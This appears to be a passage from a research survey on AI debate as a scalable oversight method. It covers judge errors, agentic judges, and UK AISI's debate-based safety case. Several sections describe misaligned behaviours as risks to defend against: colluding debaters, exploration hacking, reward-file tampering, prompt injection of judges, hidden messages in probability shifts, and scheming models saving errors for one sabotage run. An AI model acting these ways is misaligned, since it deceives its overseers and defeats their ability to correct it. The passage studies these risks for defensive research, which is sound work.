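Adding a critic reversed the decline on the programming problems, and a rebuttal improved accuracy further. The rebuttal also helped on the grid puzzles but reduced accuracy on the proofs. Letting the proposer write as much extra reasoning as a debate would use worked less well than debate on the programming problems and the puzzles, but better on the proofs.

Selecting the strongest critiques made no detectable difference. An ordinary prompted critic seemed to be enough, whereas Google DeepMind had found that a critic that didn't learn didn't help. The two results may be compatible, because choosing the best of 20 answers applies much weaker optimization pressure than a long training run. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a stronger critic may matter only once the proposer has learned to exploit the ordinary one. Its method also treats each question separately, so it can't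 reveal tricks that work on every question, which may be the easiest for a trained debater to learn. The experiment used few questions and a limited pool of critiques, so it could also have missed a small benefit.

The method is expensive even though it avoids training. A debate with a rebuttal required more than 52,000 calls to the debaters' model per question and cost about $500. Wells and colleagues spent about $250 on an entire training run, though with a much smaller model.

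### Errors that every judge shares

A majority vote cancels out independent mistakes but not shared ones. Suppose each member of a jury misjudges 20% of questions about drug trials. The table shows how often the majority is wrong if the members err independently, and if they all misjudge the same 20% because they assume that a large trial must be a good one.

| Jury size | Independent mistakes | Shared mistake |
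|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 20% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 20% |

Training makes the shared mistake more dangerous. A debater that learns to cite large, badly run trials can lead the jury to misjudge every debate, raising the error rate from 20% towards 100%.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes how this could happen with human judges. Charlie Steiner feared the same in prover-estimator debate. People may correctly answer nearly all the questions they normally encounter but still misjudge the unusual ones that trained debaters choose. Developers can see which questions the debaters choose, but they can't tell from this which human answers are wrong.

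UK AISI's proposed remedy lets Bob override the human judge on a small share, ε, of all questions. If Alice can still win, her argument doesn't depend on any particular small set of human answers. In theory, when the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that holds up even if the human's answers to any share ε of the questions are wrong. An earlier copy of Bob decides which answers to override, which keeps him consistent, as in cross-examination.

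A commenter asked how to measure ε for questions without known answers. One reply was to have larger teams of experts spend more time on a sample. Another was to raise ε until the method stopped being useful, then lower it slightly, which sets a limit on usefulness but doesn't establish safety. A further comment was that Bob might use his whole allowance on the topic under debate. Questions about a particular drug could easily make up less than 1% of those people answer, so Bob might be able to override every answer relevant to the review.

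Another approach is to choose judges who make different mistakes. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries may reduce the risk. If three jurors each misjudge a different 20% of questions, with no overlap, the majority is always right. If their errors overlap only by chance, the majority is wrong on 10.4% of questions, about half the error rate of one juror, but debaters could still learn to steer towards those questions.

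Judges on a panel also need to differ in which errors they miss, not just in which model family they come from. Zhou found that a panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the errors. Carro and colleagues found that diversity helped AI panels that discussed their verdicts, but their debaters hadn't trained against those panels, so the experiment doesn't show how a diverse panel would do once debaters had learned the weaknesses its members share.

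Human judges would face skilled persuaders. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Both sides of a debate would have this skill, so it might cancel out, but only if persuasion works at least as well for the truth as for a lie, which is the assumption that debate is supposed to test.

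Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, identify weak points in human supervision such as bias, limited attention and lack of expertise. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) adds that optimisation concentrates an AI system's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. The mistakes people catch in an early trial may therefore be a poor guide to those that remain after training.

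### Updating the judge or restraining the debaters

Brown-Cohen, Kenton and their team suspect that, without safeguards, strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent. Developers can try to prevent this by updating the judge as the debaters improve, or by limiting what the debaters can do and how hard they optimise.

Updating the judge requires reliable corrections. In prover-verifier games, these come from an answer key, which open-ended work doesn't have. Wells and colleagues suggest training the judge to agree with people on a small collection of debates, but the judge could also learn those people's systematic errors. They now think AI companies may prefer to use their most capable models as judges. Such a judge could still be non-agentic, but it would no longer be weak, and people might find it as hard to inspect as the debaters.

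Developers can leave the judge as it is if they restrain the debaters. Besides limiting Bob's words, Google DeepMind cut the learning rate to a quarter of its value in format A to keep the two-player game stable. Developers could also stop training earlier or change who speaks last. Each restriction might suppress useful arguments along with exploits, and someone has to work out which are necessary. Google DeepMind's researchers had the correct answers, so they could see that accuracy collapsed without the word limit.

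For open-ended tasks, Brown-Cohen, Kenton and their team expect people to design the rules of debate, audit the results and revise the rules, instead of judging each answer. Wells and colleagues suggest that developers could also mix in questions with known answers and watch for a decline in the judge's accuracy. But a judge that remains reliable on mathematics might still fail on drug reviews, where the researchers at Google DeepMind expect it to be harder to tell plausible arguments from sound ones.

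## What the judge must still look for itself

Even when debaters do most of the exploring, the judge has to know whether their evidence is genuine, whether they have left out anything important, what their words mean and how much each point matters. The judge can check some of this mechanically, but some of it requires the kind of search that debate is meant to hand to the debaters.

### Checking that exhibits are genuine

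Suppose the drug review's opponent cites a registry entry for the missing trial. A program can open that entry and compare its text with the opponent's quotation. This is a fixed lookup, because the opponent has said where to look and the procedure is the same whatever the program finds there. Checking whether the investigators recorded the figures honestly would take an open investigation, because nobody could list the steps in advance. Someone might compare the entry with a conference talk, notice a discrepancy and write to the hospital.

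*Beyond Risk Cues* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates the lookup of cited evidence in ScamCourt, a system for detecting scam videos. One model argues that the video is a scam, another argues that it isn't, and a third judges. Before the judge rules, a program marks a quotation as verified if it appears word for word in the named source. It marks a reference to a video frame as verified if the frame exists, even if the frame doesn't show what the debater says it does.

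Genuine quotations can still mislead. In one example, two videos offer free iTunes gift cards for about 30 seconds of using an app. One promotes a supposed gift-card generator that makes viewers install an app to unlock the codes. The other describes an ordinary rewards scheme in which viewers earn credits. A debater who quotes only the parts about the reward and the app can make either video look like the other.

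Wang and colleagues therefore measure a judge's misled rate. They take the videos that the judge classified correctly on its own, show it an argument that uses genuine evidence to support the wrong answer, and count how often its verdict changes. If it was right about 80 videos and the arguments change 20 of those verdicts, its misled rate is 25%. ScamCourt had a lower misled rate than the systems they compared it with. But its judge is given the video as well as the debate, so it can recover the missing context from the video, while the judge of the drug review has no such material.

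Some exhibits are tests that someone has to run. If a critic names an input that makes a program fail, a script can try that input without any judgement. But running code can have side effects. Kovařík and Carey's model of debate allows for "dangerous experiments", which are checks that bypass the argument and set the debaters' rewards directly. For example, a debater might submit a test that overwrites the file where the scores are kept. Developers would need to run such tests in isolation.

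### Noticing what nobody mentions

The judge learns of the missing trial only if a debater finds it and gains by raising it. Zero-sum rewards help, unless the debaters have agreed to stay silent, but raising the trial must also earn a debater more reward than easier attacks would. Google DeepMind's trained critic found real gaps but also quibbled over the wording of problems. If a critic can defeat a drug review as often with quibbles as with missing trials, training gives it little reason to search registries.

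Debaters may also be poor at presenting evidence they already have. In the 2023 experiments by Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters had access to the whole story but included less than half as much quotation in their arguments as human debaters did. About 35% of what they quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters.

Kovařík and Carey's feature debates show when a judge can reach the truth after seeing only part of the evidence. In one version, each item is independent evidence for or against a claim. The judge's belief, expressed as log-odds, is then a simple sum:

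β = p₀ + ev₁ + ev₂ + … + evₙ

Here p₀ is the judge's starting log-odds, and the ev of each item is the logarithm of its probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Each debater does best by revealing the strongest items for their own side.

Suppose a judge starts with even odds that a hospital should adopt a drug. One large trial multiplies those odds by eight, and four smaller problems each halve them. Together, the five items leave odds of 1 to 2, so the correct probability is about 33%. The table shows what the judge would believe after shorter debates.

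| Turns for each debater | For the drug | Against the drug | Judge's odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 8 | ÷ 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 | × 8 | ÷ 4 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 3 | × 8 | ÷ 8 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | × 8 | ÷ 16 | 1 to 2 | 33% |

The size of the judge's error depends on the difference between what the two sides have left unsaid. A short debate therefore works well if the remaining evidence is weak or evenly balanced, but it misleads the judge if one side has a few striking points and the other has many modest ones.

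The judge can sometimes tell that a debate was too short. If the debaters show their strongest items first, then after one turn each the judge knows that no further item against the drug can do more than halve the odds. If it also knows that three items remain, it can calculate that they might lower the odds from 4:1 to 1:2, reversing the verdict. This takes only arithmetic, but the judge has to know how many relevant items exist, and nobody knows that for the drug review.

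Claims of completeness are harder to defend than to attack. Suppose a contract has ten clauses, each equally likely to be sound or faulty as far as the judge knows, and each debater can show the judge five. If one clause is faulty, the opponent shows it and wins. If all ten are sound, the honest debater shows five of them while the opponent talks about something irrelevant. The judge hasn't seen the other five, so it puts the chance that the whole contract is sound at 1 in 32, or about 3%. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair, and whether the drug review omits anything important is one of them.

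Their judge, however, treats the exhibits as if nobody had selected them. A better judge would notice that the opponent had five chances to show a faulty clause and never did. The weight the judge should give this silence depends on how well the opponent searches. Suppose 30% of drug reviews omit an important trial. If the opponent finds and presents 90% of such trials, its silence lowers the chance of an omission to about 4%. If it finds half, the chance is about 18%, and if it finds a tenth, about 28%.

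A judge can't tell from the current debate how often the opponent finds omissions. Developers could estimate that rate beforehand by testing the opponent on reviews with planted omissions, although deliberately concealed ones may be harder to find. The judge could then use the estimate without having to search for omissions itself.

### Who should ask the questions?

So far there is little evidence that a judge who suspects something is missing benefits from asking about it when an opponent is present. Khan and colleagues found that human judges who could question the debaters were exactly as accurate as those who read a fixed transcript. An opponent who wants to win already has a reason to raise the most damaging question, which may leave the judge with little to add. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, questioning a lone consultant didn't help human judges either, though the lack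 of an opponent may explain that.

Questions can also give a judge false confidence. Requests for clarification don't count as evidence under the guarantee Zhang and colleagues proved, though they can guide later checks. A judge may follow up on whatever looks suspicious as long as every round also has a fixed chance of being a random check. The conference organiser who needed 29 random checks would need 59 rounds for the same guarantee if each round had a 50% chance of being random.

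#### Cross-examination

In cross-examination, debaters question earlier copies of their opponents. Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues tested, a debater could ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. The judge didn't see the questioning, so it took up the judge's time only when a debater quoted it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a simpler version for AI systems. A debater erases the opponent's memory of the current debate, asks whether a statement is true or false, and brings the answer back into the debate.

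Barnes and colleagues illustrate the method with prime numbers. Suppose Bob falsely claims that there are five primes up to 10, with three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". Alice asks an earlier copy of Bob whether "between" includes 5. If it doesn't, the only prime in that range is 7, so his second count is wrong. If it does, he has counted 5 twice, so his two counts don't support the total.

Holding debaters to their earlier answers also extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP. In the halving argument for PSPACE, Alice writes down the computer's entire state, so that state has to be short enough for the judge to read. For some problems in NEXP, the certificate for a "yes" may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

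Suppose Alice claims that a clash-free timetable exists for 2¹⁰⁰ events. Nobody could write it out, but Bob can ask one copy of Alice for the time and room of one event, and another copy for those of a second event. If the events clash, he shows the judge both answers. If the copies are using different timetables, Bob can ask both about one event after another until their answers differ, so Alice is committed to a single timetable.

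The judge only has to compare two answers, while Bob has to know which two events to ask about. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 formal definition lets the judge, too, question copies of the debaters, but their protocol doesn't need it to.

In practice, it may be hard to train debaters to use cross-examination. Barnes and colleagues point out that it rewards a debater for giving the same answers as its own copies while being unpredictable to its opponent, which may be another copy of the same model. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between teams of two, where teammates lose unless they make the same move but can't coordinate in secret. They think this game has no equilibrium for training to converge to.

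Cross-examination also doesn't control everything the judge learns. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out that a debater can win with true claims and still choose which to present, how to frame them and in what order. Their test case is the doubly-efficient protocol for uncertain human judgements, in which Alice states a probability at each step. When K is 1, she loses a challenge only if her probability differs from the judge's sampled estimate by at least 1/600.

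She can therefore shift many of her figures slightly with little risk of losing. If the shifts follow a consistent pattern, they can carry information about something unrelated to the question, and the amount of information grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking for persistent deviations across several rounds, which gives the judge more work. Their result concerns the information in the transcript, not whether a person would notice it or be influenced by it.

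### Weighing points that no fact can settle

In many open-ended tasks, no single faulty clause decides the matter. Suppose a city is choosing between two plans for its bus network. Debaters may be able to establish that one saves £2 million a year and that the other brings 3,000 more disabled passengers within reach of a stop, but they can't look up how much money that access is worth.

Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise all the considerations and the other could challenge any part of the summary, until they are disputing a single point. They say this works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition. For example, the total cost of a bus plan is a sum, so a false total must contain a false item. Even an average can be awkward to check. Checking the mean of 1,000 passenger ratings means splitting them in half about ten times,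 and the judge has to understand how the debaters define each group. The overall merit of a plan may not be a sum, because a low fare is worth little if the bus doesn't run.

Even if debaters state their confidence in each point, the judge must still combine the points. This is easy only when the points are independent, because the judge can then add their log-odds. If three complaints about a bus route come from the same survey, a judge that treats them as separate evidence will give them too much weight.

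The remaining suggestion is to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. Alice might say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. To rebut her, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets or makes hard to compare. In a debate about a game of Go, Alice might say that 100 moves are too few to settle who wins. The debaters then play 100 moves, with Bob trying to finish the game and Alice trying to prolong it. Her claim is wrong if Bob wins within those 100 moves.

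Debate could become useless if the best strategy were always to say that nobody can know. Developers would notice if debaters constantly pleaded ignorance, but they might not notice when a debater that should have admitted ignorance instead gave a confident answer that its opponent couldn't overturn.

Kovařík and Carey suggest that a verdict that depends on who speaks last is another warning sign. Suppose two skilled debaters leave the judge at 70% when one side has the last word and at 40% when the other does. In their model, either figure could be the debate's answer, so at least one of them is 15 points or more from the truth. Developers can check for this without knowing the right answer by holding the debate in both orders.

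A judge can weigh considerations without choosing what to look at next, so weighing doesn't make it an agent. But it needs a standard to weigh them by. For example, the city could decide before the debate how much extra cost it would accept for each additional passenger served. If the city doesn't set a standard, the judge will decide according to its own leanings, and the debaters will have reason to learn those leanings.

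### Giving the judge its own tools

The rival approach is to let the judge investigate. In their 2026 survey, You and colleagues divide agentic judges into three stages:

- Procedural judges follow a workflow that their designers fixed in advance.
- Reactive judges choose tools or helpers according to what they have found so far. One of them stops when it decides it has enough evidence.
- Self-evolving judges also revise their own standards and may remember earlier cases. One searches the web for criteria that the user never stated.

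The last ability might help with the drug review, because a judge that looked up what a good review should include might learn to search for sister trials.

Tools don't always improve verdicts. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) built a judge that compared two answers to the same request. A language model first decided whether a web-based fact checker, a code runner or a mathematics checker would help. The judge then read the tools' results and chose an answer. If no tool seemed useful, the system used an ordinary model judge.

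| Task | Judge without tools | Judge with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers, detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Hard programming problems, detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |

Tools helped most on programming, where judges without them did worse than chance because they tended to prefer incorrect solutions written by GPT-4 to correct ones from the original collection. On factual answers, a better prompt gave most of the improvement that tools did. On a set of hard mathematics problems, judges with tools were right only about 56% of the time, and judges with the detailed prompt but no tools did better. On easy programming problems, tools reduced accuracy by up to 9%.

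Findeis and colleagues also examined 30 of the system's mistakes on tasks they hadn't designed the tools for. The system had chosen the wrong tool in nine of them, and in 18 the judge was wrong both with and without tools. These judges used GPT-4o and older models, so current models would probably choose and use tools better.

The fact checker splits an answer into separate claims and searches the web for support for each. It could catch a false citation in the drug review, but it would never look for the missing trial, because no claim in the review mentions it. Using a more capable model wouldn't remove this limitation, and a judge with a browser would still have to think of the right search to find the trial.

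A judge that investigates for itself also gives debaters more to exploit. You et al. warn that tools expose judges to prompt injection, in which a web page or file contains text written to redirect the model reading it. They add that training on an agentic judge's verdicts can amplify its errors. A debater that learned which pages the judge usually consults might try to influence their content.

The table applies the three tests of how agentic a judge is. It assumes that any training scores each verdict separately unless stated otherwise.

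| What the judge does | Chooses what to examine? | Acts outside the conversation? | Has a stake beyond the present verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a debate after a program checks the quotations | No | No | No |
| Opens the source or runs the test that a debater names | No, the debater chooses | Yes, by a fixed procedure | No |
| Reads the results of cross-examination | No, the debaters ask | No | No |
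| Questions the debaters itself | Yes | No | No, but it may learn to plan within a case |
| Follows a fixed script of checks | No, the programmer chose | Yes, if the script uses tools | No |
| Chooses its own tools | Yes | Yes | No |
| Revises its standards and remembers past cases | Yes | Yes, if it uses tools | Possibly, if training rewards later results |

In the drug review, a judge that opens only the sources debaters name can confirm the missing trial but can't discover it. A judge that chooses its own searches might discover it, but that would make the judge an agent. Developers could instead give the tools to a separate investigator and show the judge only what the investigator reports, but the judge would then depend on how thoroughly and honestly the investigator had searched.

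## Whether competing debaters can be trusted with the search

A judge that relies on a single investigator can't tell what the investigator left out. If there are two rivals, each has a reason to report what the other omits. The case for giving them the search has five premises:

1. Somebody has to search, because the deciding fact may not be in the work under review.
2. Searching well means pursuing a goal.
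3. Training gives debaters one goal, which is to win.
4. A debater gains by exposing any falsehood its rival relies on.
5. After both sides have done their best, the judge recognises the truth.

If all five hold, the goal-directed searching happens only in systems whose goals oppose each other, and the judge just reads what they produce.

### Does searching require goals?

Without searching, a judge can check formal proofs and literature counts with a wide margin, but not the drug review's claim that it omits nothing important.

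It is less clear how much goal-directedness the search requires. Gillen thought research ability requires some. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a stronger argument, which the researcher Rohin Shah summarises in MIRI's *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022). In Shah's summary, plans capable of changing the world are "consequentialist", meaning roughly that their steps fit together because they lead to a particular result. The argument has more force for debaters that must find the flaw in such a plan than for debaters that must find one trial, a task far short of changing the world.

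A system can also search hard without any goal beyond its task. The debaters in the pixel game tried 10,000 continuations before each move, but all they could do was reveal another pixel. The risk is greater when a search runs for days and the searcher can affect things outside the debate.

One way to keep searches narrow is to split them among agents. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges could recognise sabotaged AI safety research. Debate gave little or no benefit over a lone judge. A swarm of agents, each investigating one specific kind of sabotage, scored about 0.09 higher on AUROC (the probability that a judge finds a random sabotaged project more suspicious than a random genuine one), but that gain was within the noise. Someone also has to think of the kinds of sabotage to look for.

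### Two advocates or one neutral investigator

Long before AI debate, economists asked when a decision-maker can rely on information from people with a stake in the decision. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts consider parties who can withhold facts but can't make false statements.

A single interested party can be enough if the decision-maker is suspicious and well informed. Suppose a product has a safety grade from 1 to 5, and its seller truthfully says "at least 3". A buyer who knows the seller wants to look good will assume the grade is exactly 3, so a seller with a 4 or a 5 has a reason to say so. But this works only because the buyer knows there is a grade to ask about. A judge who has never heard of the missing trial can't infer anything from the review's omission of it.

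Competition can make up for the judge's ignorance if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. If a judge who believes whatever it sees is about to make the wrong decision, one side would prefer the right decision and can produce the facts that support it. This is close to what debate needs, but Milgrom and Roberts also find that competition is not sufficient in general. For example, two companies selling similar drugs may both want to hide a side effect that their drugs share.

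Their model assumes that the parties already know the relevant facts and can show all of them, so it doesn't explain why anyone would work to find them.

Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole address that question in *Advocates* (1999). In their basic model, an employer can't see how hard an investigator worked and can pay only according to the decision that follows. Suppose a hospital can use a drug more widely, withdraw it, or keep its present policy. One search is for evidence in favour of the drug and another is for evidence against it. If only one search succeeds, the hospital acts on what it found, but if both succeed or both fail, the hospital keeps its present policy.

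A neutral investigator receives a bonus if the policy changes in either direction. If each search has a 40% chance of success, doing one search gives a 40% chance of the bonus. Doing both raises that to 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48%, because two successful searches cancel out. The second search adds only eight percentage points, so if a search costs one day's pay, the bonus must be at least 1/0.08 = 12.5 days' pay to make the second one worthwhile.

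Two advocates don't have this conflict. Each does one search and receives a bonus only if the hospital moves in that advocate's direction, which happens 24% of the time. A bonus of about 4.2 days' pay is enough for each.

| Chance that each search succeeds | Neutral investigator's chance of a bonus after one search | After both searches | Bonus needed for a neutral investigator | Bonus needed for each advocate |
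|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 32% | 8.3 days' pay | 6.3 days' pay |
| 40% | 40% | 48% | 12.5 days' pay | 4.2 days' pay |
| 60% | 60% | 48% | no bonus is enough | 4.2 days' pay |

The model fits debate in one respect, since debaters' rewards depend on the verdict, not on how thoroughly they searched. It also assumes that the evidence is genuine and that the two advocates do not make a deal.

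But the developers of an AI system, unlike Dewatripont and Tirole's employer, can log every search a model makes and reward a neutral investigator for thoroughness. If the logs are short enough to check and the developers know in advance which searches are right, two advocates may offer little advantage over one investigator. The case for advocates is stronger on open-ended work, where people often don't know what a thorough search would include.

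### Zero-sum rewards and shared goals

Milgrom and Roberts take the parties' interests as given. In debate, developers choose the rewards, but training determines the debaters' preferences, which may not match those rewards. UK AISI imagines starting debate training with a model already trained on large amounts of text. Such a model could already have preferences about matters other than winning.

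Suppose winning a debate is worth 1 to each of two copies of a model and losing is worth 0. Both also want the hospital to adopt the drug, which is worth v to each. If neither mentions the missing trial, each has a 50% chance of winning and the hospital adopts the drug, so each can expect 0.5 + v. If Bob presents the trial, he wins and the hospital rejects the drug, so he gets 1. He does better by keeping quiet whenever v is more than 0.5. The rewards for winning add up to 1 either way, so the game is still nominally zero-sum even though both debaters want the drug adopted.

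Training should work against this arrangement. If Bob ever presents the trial, he earns more reward than usual, and the algorithm makes him more likely to do it again. After enough repetitions, he should reliably expose omissions. Bob will stay silent only if he almost never tries presenting the trial.

In what researchers call exploration hacking, a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward so that training can't reinforce it. Suppose a debater, Bob, has 100,000 training debates in which he could expose an omission. If he has a one-in-10,000 chance of exposing it in each debate, he is almost certain to do so at least once. If his chance is one in a million, there is a 90% chance that he never does. Developers would see a stable pair of debaters in either case.

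UK AISI lists several possible tests. Developers could freeze Alice and give Bob extra training against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she was not holding back. They could also draw many answers from a model they mostly trust and keep the best, which gives a rough lower bound on how much the debaters could still improve. Neither test is conclusive, because Bob might hold back too, even with extra training, and the trusted model might never think of a strategy the debaters are missing. UK AISI says nobody knows how to get robust guarantees of exploration, and expects such guarantees to require methods for examining a model's internal workings.

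Yudkowsky thinks rivalry could fail even between very capable systems with different goals. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he imagines one AI checking another's design. The designer commits to sharing what it gains with any checker that approves the design. If the checker can verify this commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, both gain by deceiving the people in charge. He doesn't apply this argument to systems at a human level of intelligence. Copies of one model might need less capability to collude, though, since each can predict that the other will reason as it does.

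UK AISI also considers the possibility that the model standing in for human judges might deliberately misreport what people would say, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. Its main answer is that such a judge needn't be superhuman, so developers may be able to show that it is incapable of scheming. This gives developers a reason besides lower cost to keep the judge weak, but a weak judge protects them only if it still gives accurate verdicts.

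### Equal strength or different blind spots

Two copies of the same model are evenly matched, because if Alice's weights contain the knowledge she needs to construct a lie, Bob's do too. Using two copies is the easiest way to meet Irving's requirement for prover-estimator debate, that the second debater know what the first knows.

Copies of the same model are less evenly matched once they start searching. Suppose Alice finds the unfavourable trial in a small national registry while preparing the review and deliberately leaves it out. Bob has the same abilities, but he hasn't run the same searches. Letting him read Alice's search log would remove most of her advantage. But if their training data contained nothing from that registry, both copies may fail to think of searching it, and then the log wouldn't help.

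Using a different model for Bob helps with that kind of mistake, but it may leave one debater stronger than the other. Bob misses Alice's lies if she is stronger, and if he is stronger, he may defeat honest reviews with objections she can't answer in time. Developers therefore have to decide which failure worries them more, since copies seem better suited to catching deliberate omissions that draw on shared knowledge, and different models to catching unintended ones.

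Researchers don't have to choose a single pair. Bob could be a copy of Alice in half of the debates and a different model in the rest. Planting omissions in the reviews would then make it possible to compare how many each opponent finds, although this would reveal little about omissions that both models miss and the researchers don't think to plant.

### Actions that never reach the transcript

The five premises cover what debaters tell the judge but not what they do beforehand. To find the missing trial, Bob might query registries, download files and run code. He might also send misleading emails to investigators, alter a shared database or use a password he came across. If he then quotes a genuine registry entry, the judge will rightly accept it, and training will reinforce everything he did to get it.

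Rivalry offers some protection because Alice can report Bob's misconduct, provided she can see it and the rules count it against him. If both debaters benefit from the same bad practice, neither has a reason to mention it. Restricting the debate to the drug's effects would also stop the judge from penalising either debater for how they searched.

Irving and colleagues propose a stricter arrangement for systems that affect their surroundings, such as robots. Each action gets its own debate, since later actions depend on the results of earlier ones. For Bob, this would mean debating whether to send the email before he sends it. A search of 1,000 actions would need 1,000 debates during training, though a model that predicts the judge's verdicts could decide most of them.

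Developers can also limit what a search can affect. UK AISI proposes running its research agent in an offline datacentre that is reset after each task. An offline debater couldn't consult a live registry, but it could search a read-only copy. That would be enough if the developers thought to include that registry and copied it after the trial was registered. The developers would then do a small part of the search themselves by choosing where the debaters can look.

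### Can debaters have short horizons too?

The myopia that researchers want in a judge might also make debaters safer. A debater that optimizes only for the present debate has no incentive to lose it on purpose to gain a later advantage.

Irving and colleagues treat each debate as a separate game, even if the debaters remember earlier ones. They argue that memory doesn't change the best way to play, because in a repeated zero-sum game a strategy that treats each game separately does at least as well as one that doesn't. This argument depends on the debaters wanting only to win. If both also want the hospital to adopt certain drugs, memory lets them trade favours: one stays silent this week, and the other stays silent next week. Erasing their memories between debates makes such trades harder.

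Short horizons are harder to arrange within a debate, because Bob may have to open with a dull objection to corner Alice three statements later. Irving and colleagues suggest a separate agent for each step, which would leave no single agent with a whole debate to plan. But if the agents are copies that share a goal, each could still act expecting the next to continue the plan.

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) describes a protocol designed around shorter horizons. One model, the market, predicts the probability the human judge will assign to a statement after reading every argument. A second model, the adversary, adds one argument at a time and earns more reward the further each argument moves the market's prediction.

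Suppose the market starts at 30% on the statement "this review omits an important trial". If the adversary presents the missing trial, the market might move to 95%, earning the adversary a reward of 0.65. Suppose it instead presents an irrelevant trial of a different dose. A naive market might rise to 70%, but the adversary could then earn another reward by pointing out the dose and bringing the prediction back to 30%. A market trained to predict the judge's final opinion learns to account for this correction and stays at 30%, so the misleading argument earns nothing.

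The adversary's own next argument therefore takes the place of an opponent's reply. Hubinger's protocol also requires the adversary to care only about its current argument. If the market were naive, an adversary that added up its rewards could earn 0.4 by misleading the market and another 0.4 by correcting itself. Hubinger regards this requirement as an advantage over debate, in which a debater has to care about the outcome of the whole exchange.

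However, market making doesn't shorten the search behind an argument. The adversary may need hundreds of actions over several days to find the trial that it presents in one message. Its reward can be independent of everything after that message, but it still has to plan the search. Xu and Hubinger also warned about myopic training in general that rewarding a system one step at a time doesn't guarantee that it thinks that way.

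### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, UK AISI sketched one for debate, to find out what else would have to be true for the method to work.

Its example is an AI company that uses a model for its own research. One copy advises the company's staff and can't run code. Another works in the offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours on a question that would take people a week or two, and returns something like a research paper. Questions that depend on value judgements are excluded. The case that the research copy is safe rests on four claims:

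- Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
- When they play that well, the model is wrong in at most a small share, ε, of cases.
- The error rate doesn't rise above ε while the model is in use.
- The model can't cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

Debate mainly supports the second claim by making correct answers the best strategy even when people can't check them directly. To show this, UK AISI compares debate with a process that would be impractical to run, in which a human judges every line of argument and counterargument. For the argument to hold, debate has to reach nearly the same answers as that process, and the process has to give correct answers.

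Obfuscated arguments could make debate depart from the full process, so UK AISI relies on prover-estimator debate, which restricts the case to stable arguments. Human judgements must also be free of large systematic errors. Shifting definitions are also a problem, because prover-estimator debate doesn't include cross-examination. The human judge at the end of a single line of argument would never see a word used in two senses, so the shift might go undetected even in the full process.

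The first claim, about reaching the best play, needs exploration guarantees that nobody can yet provide. UK AISI thinks these may be easier to obtain than proof that a model isn't scheming. Whether a model is giving up reward it could have earned is a better-defined question than whether it is secretly planning something. The answer is useful only if the reward is right, since a model that explores thoroughly will find more ways to exploit a bad reward.

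The third claim depends on continued training. After deployment, developers keep using debates to evaluate the model's answers and actions, and they regularly retrain it on the results. A model would then have no period after its original training when it could safely stop behaving well. A version of the model trained as a checker debates the finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

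#### Why the stakes have to be low

Even with all of this, the model will sometimes be wrong. UK AISI treats each error as if a skilled schemer had chosen it to do as much damage as possible, so the model counts as safe only if that damage is tolerable.

Suppose the research copy takes 10,000 actions in a run and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being bad, so that a run contains ten bad actions on average. If sabotaging a project takes at least 30 bad actions, the chance of that many in one run is about one in four million, but if one is enough, sabotage is almost certain.

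A scheming model could choose when to make errors, so its errors wouldn't be independent. Over 100 runs, the same error rate allows 1,000 bad actions, and a model could save them all for one run without raising its average. UK AISI's argument therefore requires each run to be isolated from the others, which is the purpose of resetting the datacentre. UK AISI acknowledges that copies of the same model might still coordinate without communicating, or interfere with the reset. Subtly misleading papers could also do damage slowly, even if none of their statements were false.

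In high-stakes settings, the fourth claim fails because a single error may cause a catastrophe. The third fails too, since retraining afterwards would be too late. UK AISI hopes to extend the method by running debates on many candidate actions before the model takes any of them, but it presents this as an early idea. It also says that the case as a whole isn't strong with current techniques. It argues for working on low-stakes systems because they might do alignment research that makes later, more dangerous systems safer.

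### Irving and Yudkowsky

Whether that research would arrive in time depends partly on how hard the remaining problem is. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records a 90-minute debate on scalable oversight between Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving at a conference in August 2026. Irving was the lead researcher on the original debate proposal, had worked at UK AISI, and was by then chief scientist of a new organisation, Resolution.

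Yudkowsky and Irving began by taking turns stating beliefs that the other might reject, while the listener held up a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky said that current human institutions, or anything close to them, probably can't solve superalignment, the problem of aligning AI systems far more capable than people. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

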